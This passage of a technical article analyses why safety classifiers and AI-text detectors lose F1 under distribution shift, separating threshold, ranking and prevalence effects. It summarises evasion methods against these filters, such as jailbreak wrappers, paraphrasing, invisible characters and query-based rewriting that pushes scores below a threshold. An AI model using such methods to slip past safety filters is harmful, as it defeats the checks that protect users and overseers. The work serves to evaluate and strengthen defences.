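For paraphrases, Φ⁻¹(0.858) is 1.071, so d is 1.515. If the classes are also equal in size, the best threshold lies about 0.47 above the harmless mean and gives an F1 of 0.785. Doing the same for each row gives the last column below.

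| Domain | F1 lost at the frozen threshold | Regained by relocation | F1, relocated | Best F1 in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | – | 0.012 | 0.937 | 0.938 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.366 | 0.105 | 0.664 | 0.778 |
| Paraphrases | 0.191 | 0.035 | 0.769 | 0.785 |
| English round trip | −0.025 | 0 | 0.950 | 0.942 |
| Chinese | 0.194 | −0.012 | 0.719 | 0.744 |
| French | 0.237 | 0.061 | 0.749 | 0.729 |

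Outside WildJailbreak, F1 at the relocated threshold is always within 0.025 of the model's best value, so relocation seems to have raised F1 about as far as the scores' ranking allows. In the model, the fall in AUROC alone lowers F1 by 0.153 on paraphrases, 0.194 on Chinese and 0.209 on French. That is at least four-fifths of the actual loss in each case, and nearly all of it on Chinese.

This is only a rough check. The scores from a set of decision trees don't form bell curves, but this matters less than it may seem because the best F1 depends only on the order of the scores. The model's ROC curve must be roughly right, and the classes must be about equal in size. Luo and colleagues don't state the class mix of the rewritten sets, but such a close fit would be unlikely if the mix were very uneven.

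WildJailbreak is the exception. Its oracle F1 was 0.678, so the threshold gap was 0.119, about a third of the total loss. Relocation closed most of that gap. The oracle F1 is well below the model's 0.778, probably because of the class mix. The oracle threshold's F1 must be at least as high as the F1 from flagging every prompt, so at most 51% of the WildJailbreak prompts were harmful. When the researchers weighted the two classes equally, the oracle F1 rose to 0.796.

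### What it means for a ranking to survive

Researchers disagree about how high a classifier's AUROC must be before they blame its errors on the threshold. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-written text, reports an AUROC of 0.806 for one detector on unfamiliar text. It attributes the detector's many false positives to a fundamental inability to separate the classes, not just to a misplaced threshold. The harmfulness score had a similar AUROC of 0.802 on Chinese prompts, but Luo and colleagues use those prompts as evidence that thresholds fail before rankings do.

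The second reading is defensible if "survived" means that the score still carries a lot of information. At an AUROC of 0.8, the score ranks four out of five pairs of positive and negative examples correctly. But the ranking did not survive on paraphrases, Chinese or French if "survived" means that a better threshold would restore the old performance.

How well the ranking holds on new data also depends on the choice of classifier and underlying language model, even when that choice makes little difference in distribution. Luo and colleagues replaced the decision trees with two simpler methods, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, using the same attention weights. All three had an AUROC near 0.98 in distribution. Averaged over the five new domains in the table and a Japanese translation, the trees had 0.75, the support vector machine 0.64 and logistic regression 0.55, which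 is close to chance. When the researchers repeated the WildJailbreak test with Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and Phi as the underlying language model, AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.85, although all four had scored at least 0.96 in distribution.

### Holding out whole datasets

Ordinary tests can miss such losses because the test prompts come from the same collections as the training prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* examined this with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. These cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secrets, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in an email or web page to take over the model that reads it. The classifier was a logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B's internal activations. The study first merged a very small set of password-extraction attempts into a much larger one of the same kind. It then held out each dataset in turn, training the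 classifier on the others and testing it on the one held out.

AUROC was 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation, which mixes the datasets before splitting them, and 0.912 with whole datasets held out, a difference of 8.4 points. The difference was between 8.0 and 16.5 points on three other language models.

A likely reason is that the classifier partly learns to recognise datasets. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising one of these is enough to determine the label. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. None of the seven standard remedies tested, such as removing the directions in the activations that identify datasets, raised accuracy on held-out datasets by more than 0.7 points.

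At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier's error rates varied widely between datasets. Among the harmless datasets, it flagged 0.4% of the prompts in Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, but 17.4% of the business emails in Enron. It caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent and 42.8% of those in HarmBench.

For the datasets that contain both classes, the study also looked for the threshold with the best F1. As mentioned earlier, these ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. What developers would lose by staying at 0.5 varied just as widely:

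- On BIPIA, a set of prompt injections, F1 was 17 points below the best. But 95% of BIPIA's prompts are malicious, so blocking all of them would give an F1 of 0.976. AUROC was only 0.655. A threshold of 0.01 raises F1 there mostly by flagging nearly everything.
- On deepset, where 37% of the prompts are malicious, the loss was 8 points, and the best threshold was again 0.01.
- On jayavibhav, a balanced set, the loss was under 1 point even though the best threshold was 0.73. The classifier was nevertheless bad at this dataset. Its accuracy was 69.1% when the study held the dataset out, compared with 94.5% on a test split when the dataset had been part of training.
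- On safeguard, the loss was also under 1 point, and here the classifier really did work, with an AUROC of 0.994.

The distance between the old threshold and the best one is a poor measure of how much F1 the old one loses. On jayavibhav, the best threshold was far from 0.5, but moving to it would have barely improved F1 because the problem was the ranking.

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 raised F1 from 0.793 to 0.848 across all pooled held-out predictions. These figures need some caution because they combine scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, whose scales may not match.

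### One threshold for many languages

The clearest evidence that languages need different thresholds comes from outside safety. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tested systems that classify users' requests and hand off those where their confidence is below a threshold. The threshold needed to keep errors to 5% among the requests the system handled itself was 0.52 in English and ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across the other languages. With a common threshold of 0.9, a system based on gpt-6-luna handled 72% of the English requests it had classified correctly, but only 51% of the Swahili ones.

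*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) offers an explanation based on 25 models and 13 languages other than English. Accuracy always fell outside English, but confidence fell only about half as far, so predictions made with the same confidence were wrong more often. The loss was small in widely used languages and large in Swahili and Tamil. The study recommends choosing a separate threshold for each language with a few hundred labelled examples, and checking it on text that people wrote or translated, because test sets translated by language models understate the problem.

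Choosing a separate threshold for each language can make a large difference or very little. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) compared separate thresholds with a common one for detecting watermarks, which are statistical patterns that a developer builds into a model's output. Where detection already worked well, separate thresholds raised or lowered recall by about 0.03. But one watermark on the Gemma model went undetected in every language with the common threshold, and separate thresholds restored almost all of the detection.

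The evidence for safety classifiers is more disputed. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on a multilingual safety filter, suggests that a filter with a good F1 in English can do badly in other languages because training never exercised its decision boundary in them. This explanation is plausible, but F1 and error rates at one threshold can't confirm it, since a worse ranking would produce the same results.

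*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes a study by Aziz and colleagues that tested three families of language models in 23 languages. A direction in the models' activations that separated harmful from harmless prompts in widely used languages worked almost as well in languages with little training data, but the models' refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 87.9% to 43.9%. Resetting a decision threshold with a small number of examples in the target language recovered much of the loss. Aziz and colleagues concluded that the models still represent harm properly and that the failure is mainly in calibration.

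Balani and Panda think the harmless prompts in that study were too easy because they looked nothing like the harmful ones. They trained probes on English prompts, tested them in nine other languages, and compared two kinds of harmless prompt. The easy ones were ordinary instructions, and the hard ones came from XSTest, which contains both safe requests with alarming wording, such as the earlier example of killing a Python process, and unsafe requests that resemble them.

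| Language | AUROC, easy | AUROC, hard |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

These figures are for Qwen2.5-7B, and a second model, Aya Expanse, gave similar ones. Poor machine translation could explain some of the decline, especially in Amharic, which had the worst translations, but not all of it. The Telugu and Vietnamese translations were about equally good by an automatic measure, but AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and 0.019 in Vietnamese between easy and hard prompts. Telugu also uses many more tokens per word, which may weaken the signal, though with nine languages Balani and Panda could not separate this effect from that of the amount of training data.

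The two studies are compatible. A threshold reset can help a filter separate bomb-making requests from soup recipes in Swahili, because the ranking of those prompts is intact. It will help much less with safe requests that sound dangerous, where false alarms tend to occur. Balani and Panda didn't measure decisions at a fixed threshold, so we don't know how much F1 such a filter would lose.

### Paraphrased human and machine text

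Detectors of AI-written text face the same problem, with machine-written text as the class to flag. They also show more clearly than the harmfulness score how a threshold can fail while the ranking holds. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested nine detectors on 720 machine-written and 1,440 human-written texts. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of unaltered human texts, then altered both classes of text without changing the threshold.

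Most earlier studies altered only the machine text, which can be very misleading. Shill and Nandi tested a detector based on log-likelihood, the average probability that a language model assigns to the words, against an attack that inserts invisible characters. The detector's AUROC rose from 0.752 to 0.996 when they altered only the machine text, but it was 0.576 when they altered both human and machine text, and the detector then flagged 98% of the human texts.

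Paraphrasing had a similar but subtler effect. When only the machine texts were paraphrased, AUROC rose for five of the nine detectors, but all nine caught fewer machine texts at the fixed threshold. For Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two language models, AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935 while recall fell from 0.74 to 0.68. Paraphrasing made the machine texts' scores more alike, so fewer of them scored below typical human texts, but fewer also reached this strict threshold.

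The next table shows what happened to three detectors when both classes changed. F1 is calculated from the two rates, assuming the classes are equal in size.

| Detector | Change to both classes | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | none | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| | paraphrase | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| | synonyms | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
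| | extra spaces | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | none | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| | paraphrase | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| | synonyms | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| | extra spaces | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| Log-likelihood | none | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| | paraphrase | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| | synonyms | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| | extra spaces | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

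Extra spaces between words hardly affected how well Fast-DetectGPT ranked the texts (the change in AUROC was not statistically significant), but recall fell from 0.69 to 0.49. The false positive rate also fell below the permitted 1%, so there was room to lower the threshold.

Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms had a similar effect on the log-likelihood detector. Taking the original distance between the two classes' average scores as 1, Shill and Nandi found that the average fell by 0.93 for machine texts and 0.77 for human texts. This left 84% of the distance between the classes but put nearly all the texts below the old threshold. For Binoculars, the averages fell by 0.74 for machine texts and 0.30 for human texts, leaving only 56% of the distance, and here AUROC did fall significantly. A lower threshold would probably recover only part of the lost F1.

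The same kind of rewriting can also require opposite threshold changes for different detectors. After paraphrasing, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20% of human texts, so its threshold would have to rise to restore the 1% false positive rate, which would reduce recall even further. The log-likelihood detector flagged almost no human texts, so its threshold would have to fall.

Shill and Nandi did not test new thresholds, so their results don't show how much F1 would recover if the thresholds were moved. They found that collapsing repeated spaces restored recall to 90–100% of its original value for all nine detectors, with the thresholds unchanged. Similar cleaning can't undo synonym swaps or paraphrases, because there is no way to tell what the original words were.

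### Rewriting to evade a classifier

Ordinary paraphrasing and translation can change the scores of both classes. Adversarial rewriting tends to lower mainly the harmful scores, even in tests that rewrite both classes the same way. Luo and colleagues, for example, put jailbreak wrappers around both harmful and harmless requests. The average effects they report imply that the wrappers lowered the mean score of the harmful requests by about 0.22 and raised that of the harmless ones by about 0.03. AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.803. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, recall fell from 55% to 35%. This is close to the bell-curve case in which only the harmful scores move, where no threshold can recover the whole loss.

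Attackers who can query a detector lower its performance more. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark of rewritten texts, cites an attack that generates several paraphrases and keeps the ones that most reduce the detector's score. The attack cut the accuracy of RADAR, a detector designed to withstand paraphrasing, from 90.0% to 45.4%. Shill and Nandi cite a commercial service for disguising AI-written text that lowered Binoculars' F1 from 0.750 to 0.553, and a paraphraser trained by reinforcement learning to evade detectors that reduced average recall to 0.001 at a 1% false positive rate.

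A test that rewrites both classes is less realistic for attacks like these, because people who write harmless texts have no reason to optimise them against a detector. In a real attack, the scores of harmless texts stay roughly the same. Lowering the threshold to catch the disguised texts would therefore flag more harmless ones, and an attacker who can still query the detector could rewrite texts to score below the new threshold.

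## How much of the loss comes from a change in prevalence?

If harmful prompts become rarer, a filter's F1 falls even when its scores, threshold and error rates stay the same. The fall can be large or negligible, depending mainly on what share of harmless prompts the filter flags.

### F1 at a fixed operating point

Let π be the prevalence, R the recall and F the false positive rate. As shares of all prompts, the true positives are πR, the false negatives π(1 − R) and the false positives (1 − π)F. Putting these into F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) gives

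F1 = 2πR / (π(1 + R) + (1 − π)F)

In the bell-curve example, a threshold of 1 gives a recall of 0.841 and a false positive rate of 0.159. The table shows how F1 changes at that threshold as harmful prompts become rarer. AUROC is 0.921 in every row.

| Prevalence | Precision | F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.667 |
| 10% | 0.371 | 0.515 | 0.182 |
| 1% | 0.051 | 0.096 | 0.020 |

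At 1% prevalence, about 19 of every 20 flagged prompts are harmless, even though the filter makes the same decision about each prompt as before.

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by π makes it easier to read:

F1 = 2R / (1 + R + kF), where k = (1 − π)/π is the number of harmless prompts per harmful one

Prevalence affects F1 only through k, the ratio of negatives to positives, which is multiplied by the false positive rate. A filter with no false positives therefore has the same F1 at any prevalence. For a very strict filter, with a recall of 0.5 and a false positive rate of 0.001, F1 falls only from 0.666 at 50% prevalence to 0.625 at 1%.

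At a fixed operating point, F1 rises as harmful prompts become more common, so a test set of mostly harmful prompts inflates a filter's F1. A filter that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 0.873 on the held-out BeaverTails prompts, 78% of which are harmful.

### The same fall in prevalence with two outcomes

Verma's fake-news tests show how much the false positive rate matters. On new topics, where the share of fake articles was 11.9% instead of 46.1%, precision fell from 0.993 to 0.701, while recall fell only from 0.988 to 0.950. Verma interprets the large drop in precision and small drop in recall as a sign that the threshold no longer suits the prevalence.

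The change in prevalence alone would not have lowered precision to 0.701. On the original topics, the classifier flagged 24 of 4,186 real articles, a false positive rate of 0.6%. With that rate and the old recall, precision at the new prevalence would have been 0.959. The observed precision implies a false positive rate of about 5.5%, nearly ten times the original rate.

The table combines each set of error rates with each class mix. The top-left and bottom-right figures are the classifier's actual results in the two tests. The bottom-left figure comes from the test in which Verma discarded real articles to restore the old mix, and the top-right figure comes from the formula.

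| Error rates | Recall | False positive rate | F1 at 46.1% fake | F1 at 11.9% fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original topics | 0.988 | 0.006 | 0.9905 | 0.9730 |
| New topics | 0.950 | 0.055 | 0.9427 | 0.8067 |

If prevalence changes first, it lowers F1 by less than 0.02, and the new error rates lower it by the remaining 0.166. If the error rates change first, they lower F1 by 0.048, and the change in prevalence lowers it by another 0.136. The results differ because k multiplies F, so the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Both calculations are correct, and the data don't determine which order is right. The 0.048 loss that remained after Verma restored the old prevalence is therefore the effect of the new error rates at the old prevalence only.

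In a second test, Verma trained the classifier on older articles and tested it on newer ones. The share of fake articles fell almost as far as in the first test, to 11.3%, but F1 only fell to 0.977. The false positive rate stayed below 1%, so the extra real articles produced few false alarms. For this classifier, a large fall in prevalence did little harm when the real articles didn't also score higher.

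Restoring the old class mix can also make a failed classifier look much better than it is. Verma fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on the same articles. Its F1 was 0.999 on the original topics and 0.259 on the new ones. Restoring the old mix raised the second figure to 0.689, but flagging every article at that mix would give an F1 of 0.631. The classifier flagged about 77% of real articles at either mix, so the higher F1 doesn't show that prevalence caused most of the loss.

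DistilBERT's problem was mostly its threshold. Its AUROC on the new topics was still 0.965, and the oracle threshold would have given an F1 of 0.802 with no change to the class mix. Ordinary validation didn't reveal the problem, because F1 was 0.9995 on held-out articles from the training topics.

### The best threshold moves as well

So far the threshold has stayed fixed. When prevalence changes, the threshold with the best F1 changes too, so moving the threshold can recover part of the lost F1. These are the best thresholds for the bell-curve example.

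| Prevalence | F1 at a threshold of 1 | Best threshold | Best F1 | Recall at best | False positive rate at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.841 | 0.84 | 0.844 | 0.876 | 0.200 |
| 10% | 0.515 | 1.69 | 0.612 | 0.622 | 0.046 |
| 1% | 0.096 | 2.47 | 0.321 | 0.319 | 0.007 |

When prevalence falls from 50% to 10%, F1 at the old threshold falls by 0.327. Moving the threshold from 1 to 1.69 recovers 0.097 of that, or about 30%. No threshold recovers the other 70%, although the ranking is as good as before. At 1% prevalence, the recoverable share is again about 30%.

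An operator may not want to recover even the part of the loss that a new threshold can recover. The best threshold at 1% prevalence misses more than two-thirds of harmful prompts. Its F1 is higher than the old threshold's because it produces far fewer false alarms, and F1 weights a false alarm and a missed attack equally. A safety team that chose the old threshold because it caught 84% of attacks, and that had enough staff to review the false alarms, would have no reason to move it. A threshold gap that comes purely from prevalence means that F1 is now highest at a different trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks, not that the filter has deteriorated.

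### Half of the best F1

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) show in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that when the scores are calibrated probabilities, the best threshold for F1 is half of the best achievable F1.

The reason is easiest to see by flagging one prompt at a time. The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, equals the number of flagged prompts plus the number of harmful ones. Suppose the filter flags one more prompt, which has probability p of being harmful:

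- The numerator, 2TP, rises by 2p on average.
- The denominator rises by 1, because there is one more flagged prompt and the number of harmful ones is the same.

Adding 2p to the top of a fraction and 1 to the bottom raises the fraction only if 2p is greater than its current value. Flagging the extra prompt therefore improves F1 if p > F1/2. At the best threshold no further improvement is possible, so the cut-off must be at half of the best F1. (This treats the number of prompts as large, so that averages are a good guide.)

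F1 can't exceed 1, so the best cut-off on a calibrated probability is never above 0.5. In the bell-curve example it is 0.42 at 50% prevalence, 0.31 at 10% and 0.16 at 1%.

These probability cut-offs fall as harmful prompts become rarer, while the raw-score thresholds in the table above rise, but both describe the same decisions. At 50% prevalence, a raw score of 1 means a 50% chance that the prompt is harmful. At 10% prevalence, the same score means only a 10% chance, and the chance reaches 31% at a score of 1.69.

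An operator whose scores were calibrated on the source domain can make this conversion directly. Going from equal classes to 10% prevalence divides the odds of harm by 9 at every score. An old probability of 0.80 has odds of 4, which become 0.44, or a probability of 0.31. The cut-off on the old probabilities therefore has to rise from 0.42 to 0.80. The operator needs to know the new prevalence and may have to estimate it without labels. The conversion also assumes that nothing else has changed.

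If only the prevalence has changed, moving the threshold is also enough. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that the best threshold on the true probability of the positive class gives the highest F1 any classifier can reach, and that any score that ranks inputs in the same order can do equally well. A change in prevalence alone multiplies all the odds by the same factor, which keeps that order. A score that was ideal for F1 at the old prevalence is therefore still ideal at the new one, and retraining the classifier could not improve on the best new threshold.

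Under the half-of-F1 rule, a classifier whose score carries no information gets its best F1 by flagging every prompt. With such a score, every prompt has the same probability of harm, π. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), and half of that is π/(1 + π), which is below π, so every prompt is above the cut-off. Lipton and colleagues consider this behaviour undesirable because positive examples are usually rare.

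The rule also makes the cut-off depend on prevalence, unlike a cost-based threshold. Surgeons who operate on any tumour with at least a 10% chance of malignancy can keep that cut-off in a hospital where malignant tumours are rarer, provided the probabilities are correct there. A cut-off chosen to maximise F1 would change between the two hospitals, even if each error had the same consequences in both.

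### Weighting the classes equally

One way to take prevalence out of a comparison is to weight the examples so that each class counts for half of the total, on both the source and the target domain. In the earlier table of ten prompts, each of the four harmful prompts would get a weight of 1/8 and each of the six harmless ones a weight of 1/12. This leaves recall, the false positive rate and AUROC unchanged, but F1 becomes

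F1 = 2R / (1 + R + F)

which is the earlier formula with π = 0.5. For the ten prompts, F1 rises from 0.67 to 0.72. Unlike discarding examples from the larger class, weighting uses all the data.

Luo and colleagues did this for their harmfulness score on WildJailbreak. They chose the threshold with the best equally weighted F1 on the source data. On WildJailbreak, that threshold had an equally weighted F1 of 0.790, compared with 0.796 for the oracle threshold, so the threshold gap was 0.006. On the unweighted data, a threshold frozen at 0.5 had an F1 of 0.559 and a gap of 0.119.

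Prevalence doesn't account for the whole difference between 0.559 and 0.790, because the threshold rule changed as well. Luo and colleagues also derived a threshold by calibrating the score on source data, and with the class mix unchanged it had an F1 of 0.667 on WildJailbreak. So about 0.108 of the difference comes from using a better source threshold than 0.5, and about 0.123 from weighting the classes equally. The two source-based thresholds may not be identical, but each came within about 0.01 of its oracle.

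The gap on WildJailbreak nearly disappeared when the researchers chose the threshold more carefully on the source data, without using any WildJailbreak labels or changing its class mix, so prevalence was not the main cause. It did lower the highest F1 that any threshold could reach.

Those figures also tighten the earlier limit of 51% on the share of WildJailbreak prompts that were harmful. On the unweighted data, the threshold that gave 0.796 with equal weights can have an F1 of at most 0.678, the oracle's value there. Many combinations of recall and false positive rate give an equally weighted F1 of 0.796, and the one compatible with the highest prevalence is R = 1 and F = 0.513. Putting these into the formula gives

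2π / (2π + 0.513(1 − π)) ≤ 0.678, so π ≤ 0.35

At most 35% of the WildJailbreak prompts were harmful, compared with 78% of the held-out BeaverTails prompts. A filter that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 0.873 on the BeaverTails prompts and at most 0.519 on WildJailbreak. This drop of at least 0.354 would come entirely from the change in prevalence, because the filter doesn't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. The harmfulness score's F1 fell by 0.366.

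The loss of 0.366 can be split into rough parts:

| Part of the loss | F1 |
|---|---|
| Threshold gap, unweighted data | 0.119 |
| Lower best F1 because harmful prompts are rarer than 50% | 0.118 |
| Lower best F1 at equal class sizes | 0.141 |
| Correction, because 0.5 was not the best source threshold | −0.012 |

The third row assumes that the best in-distribution F1, 0.937, would be about the same with equal class sizes. The bell-curve model gives 0.938 for a score with the same AUROC, but if most of the in-distribution prompts were harmful, the true figure could be lower, and more of the loss would be due to prevalence. The split also depends on the order in which the changes are counted, as it did for fake news, because a change in prevalence lowers F1 more when the ranking is already worse. Prevalence, ranking and the threshold each account for roughly a third of the loss, but the data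 don't support a more exact split.

Weighting also reduced the score's ECE on WildJailbreak from 0.366 to 0.149. It didn't change any scores, so a large part of the apparent miscalibration came from the different class mix.

### Gaps that equal weighting leaves

Luo and colleagues repeated the WildJailbreak test with five other scores. Two had small gaps, 0.005 and 0.008, like the harmfulness score's. The one with the 0.008 gap was modelled on AttentionDefense, which measures how much attention a language model gives to its system prompt. Its F1 was 0.724 with the source threshold and 0.732 with the oracle.

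The other three scores had gaps of 0.099, 0.149 and 0.305. One of them, modelled on HiddenDetect, measures how strongly the model tends towards refusal words in each layer. Another measures the model's activations along a direction associated with refusing. Prevalence can't explain these gaps, because the classes had equal weight both when the researchers chose the threshold and when they tested it, so the scores within the classes must have changed.

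In the worst case, F1 was 0.420 at the source threshold and 0.725 at the oracle threshold. With equally weighted classes, flagging every prompt would have given 0.667. If the filter flagged harmful prompts at least as often as harmless ones, an F1 of 0.420 means its recall was between 27% and 36%, so it missed most attacks. The score still had an AUROC of 0.784, so a lower threshold would have caught many more.

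The size of the gap depended little on the quality of the ranking. Of the six scores, the one with the lowest AUROC (0.743) had the smallest gap, while another with an AUROC of 0.840 had a gap of 0.099. A developer could not have used AUROC to predict which of these scores would need a new threshold.

### Matching the threshold to the prevalence

Knowing the prevalence can also help correct a threshold that failed for another reason. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers to detect pneumonia in children's chest X-rays. They chose thresholds on validation images from the training pool and tested them on the dataset's official test set of 618 images. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of healthy patients correctly cleared.

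Balanced accuracy was 0.787 with the validation threshold and 0.870 with the oracle threshold. The researchers then tried a rule that needs no test labels. It sets the threshold so that the share of images flagged matches an assumed prevalence. This raised balanced accuracy to 0.863, which recovers 92% of the gap.

Vangala and colleagues conclude that the failure is connected to the target distribution, and that optimising the threshold better on the validation data would not have solved it. That seems right, but a change in prevalence can't have caused the failure. Balanced accuracy at a given threshold is (R + 1 − F)/2, which doesn't contain π. If the scores within each class had stayed the same, the best threshold for balanced accuracy would have stayed the same, whatever happened to the share of sick children. Apart from sampling noise, the gap must come from changes in the scores within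 the classes.

Other results in the study fit this explanation. At their validation thresholds, the eight pretrained networks each caught at least 96% of the pneumonia cases but also flagged between 33% and 44% of the normal X-rays. When the researchers trained a separate classifier to tell training images from test images, it had an AUROC of 0.898 on normal X-rays and 0.664 on those showing pneumonia. The normal X-rays therefore differed more between the training and test sets, and the networks also misclassified them more often.

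This also explains why the rule worked. One of the networks flagged about 76% of the test images, but only 62.5% of the test images showed pneumonia. Raising its threshold until the two shares matched would remove mainly false positives. An operator can detect that a network is flagging too many images by comparing the share it flags with the true prevalence, whether the cause is a change in prevalence or a shift in the scores.

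How well the rule works depends on how accurate the assumed prevalence is, and Vangala and colleagues don't propose it for general use. Someone could plausibly supply the prevalence in their setting, but an operator of a safety filter would find this harder, because the share of harmful prompts can change whenever attackers start or stop a campaign.

### Do ROC curves ignore prevalence?

Textbooks often say that a ROC curve doesn't depend on prevalence, and this is true when prevalence changes by duplication, as in the earlier example of copying every harmless prompt. Real traffic rarely changes that way, so the curve may change when prevalence does.

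In 2005, Geoffrey Webb and Kai Ming Ting warned against using ROC curves to predict how a classifier will perform under a new class distribution. The prediction can fail, they argued, when a class contains subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates, or when the class depends causally on the attributes that the classifier uses. In either case, a change in prevalence tends to come with a change in the distribution of scores within a class. Tom Fawcett and Peter Flach replied that the objection applies mainly to problems where the attributes cause the class. They thought the curve would often hold where the class causes the attributes, as a disease causes symptoms.

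The two sides agree that the condition that matters is a stable distribution of scores within each class, but they disagree about how often it holds. For safety filters, the warning about subclasses seems more relevant, because "harmful" covers many kinds of request and a sudden increase in attacks is likely to involve one or two of them.

In an invented example, a filter receives 1,000 harmless prompts, whose scores have mean 0, along with 50 blatant attacks with mean 3 and 50 subtle ones with mean 1. Scores within each group have standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 1. Then somebody publishes a new jailbreak, and the number of subtle attacks rises to 350.

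| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 9% | 29% |
| Recall | 0.739 | 0.560 |
| False positive rate | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| AUROC | 0.872 | 0.788 |
| F1 | 0.444 | 0.572 |
| F1, classes weighted equally | 0.779 | 0.651 |

The filter scores each type of prompt as before, but AUROC falls because a larger share of the harmful prompts are now hard to detect. F1 rises because harmful prompts are more common. An operator who monitored only F1 would think the filter had improved, when it was missing 44% of attacks instead of 26%. Equal weighting removes the effect of prevalence and correctly shows a decline. It can't show that the decline comes from the mix of attacks, because it gives every harmful prompt the same weight, whatever its type.

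The fake-news tests contain both situations. When Verma split the articles by date, prevalence fell by three-quarters and the error rates hardly changed, so the old ROC curve would have been a good guide. When Verma split them by topic, fake articles also became rarer, but the real articles changed from American politics in the training data to world news in the test data, which the classifier was more likely to flag.

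## How much of the loss comes from calibration?

Many programs apply a threshold of 0.5 when the developer doesn't set one. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a manual page for the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives 0.5 as the default for classifiers that output probabilities and warns that this is probably not the best choice. Luo and colleagues also fixed the threshold on their harmfulness score at 0.5. A threshold chosen more carefully on the source data did much better on WildJailbreak, so part of the loss came from a mistake the developer could have corrected before seeing any new data.

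### When 0.5 is the right threshold

Suppose that a prompt has probability p of being harmful, that blocking a harmless prompt costs a, and that letting a harmful one through costs b. The expected cost is (1 − p) × a for flagging the prompt and p × b for letting it through. Flagging costs no more than letting it through when

(1 − p) × a ≤ p × b, which is the same as p ≥ a / (a + b)

The right-hand side is the cost-based threshold. It equals 0.5 only if the two errors cost the same. If a missed attack costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1, like the one the surgeons used.

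Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general version in which correct decisions can also have costs or benefits, and the amounts can vary by input. In one example, a bank loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent card payment and earns 2% if it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20, because it annoys the customer. The bank should then refuse a $50 payment if the probability of fraud is at least 23%, but a $1,000 payment if it is at least 3.8%.

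All of these thresholds apply to true probabilities. Among prompts that an uncalibrated classifier scores at 0.5, 20% or 80% might be harmful, so there is no particular reason to set the threshold there, even if both kinds of error are equally bad.

A threshold of 0.5 also does not necessarily maximise F1 when the scores are calibrated. The best threshold for F1 is half of the best F1, so it depends on the other prompts too. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a probability of 0.1. If that is the highest probability in the batch, the rule flags the item. In a large batch where every other item has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is close to 2/3, so the item would need a probability above 1/3 to be flagged.

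The rule can also be expressed as the weight it gives a missed attack relative to a false alarm. In the bell-curve example, the cut-off of 0.42 at 50% prevalence would be best for an operator who considered a missed attack 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm. At 1% prevalence, the ratio is 5.2. The formula for F1 counts each error once, but catching another harmful prompt also raises the numerator, and this matters more when F1 is low. Few operators would want the relative weight of a missed attack to depend on how well their filter works.

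### Platt scaling on ten prompts

Platt scaling converts scores into probabilities by fitting a curve to labelled examples. Platt (1999) designed it for support vector machines, whose outputs can be any number. The classifier stays as it is, and the developer fits a much smaller model to its output f:

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(A × f + B))

A is negative when a higher output means more harm. The method chooses the values of A and B that make the observed labels most probable, which is called maximum likelihood, according to a reference page from EPFL, a Swiss university. To avoid overfitting, the developer can fit A and B on examples that the classifier did not train on. The original method also replaces the labels 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme targets. *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, by Lin, Lin and Weng, gives an improved fitting algorithm that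 avoids numerical difficulties.

For a score that already lies between 0 and 1, one can use its log-odds as f. Fitting the curve to the ten prompts from the first table, without adjusting the labels, gives A = −1.36 and B = 0.55. To convert a score, take its log-odds, multiply by 1.36, subtract 0.55, and turn the result back into a probability. Here are six of the ten:

| Prompt | Score | Log-odds | New log-odds | New probability |
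|---|---|---|---|---|
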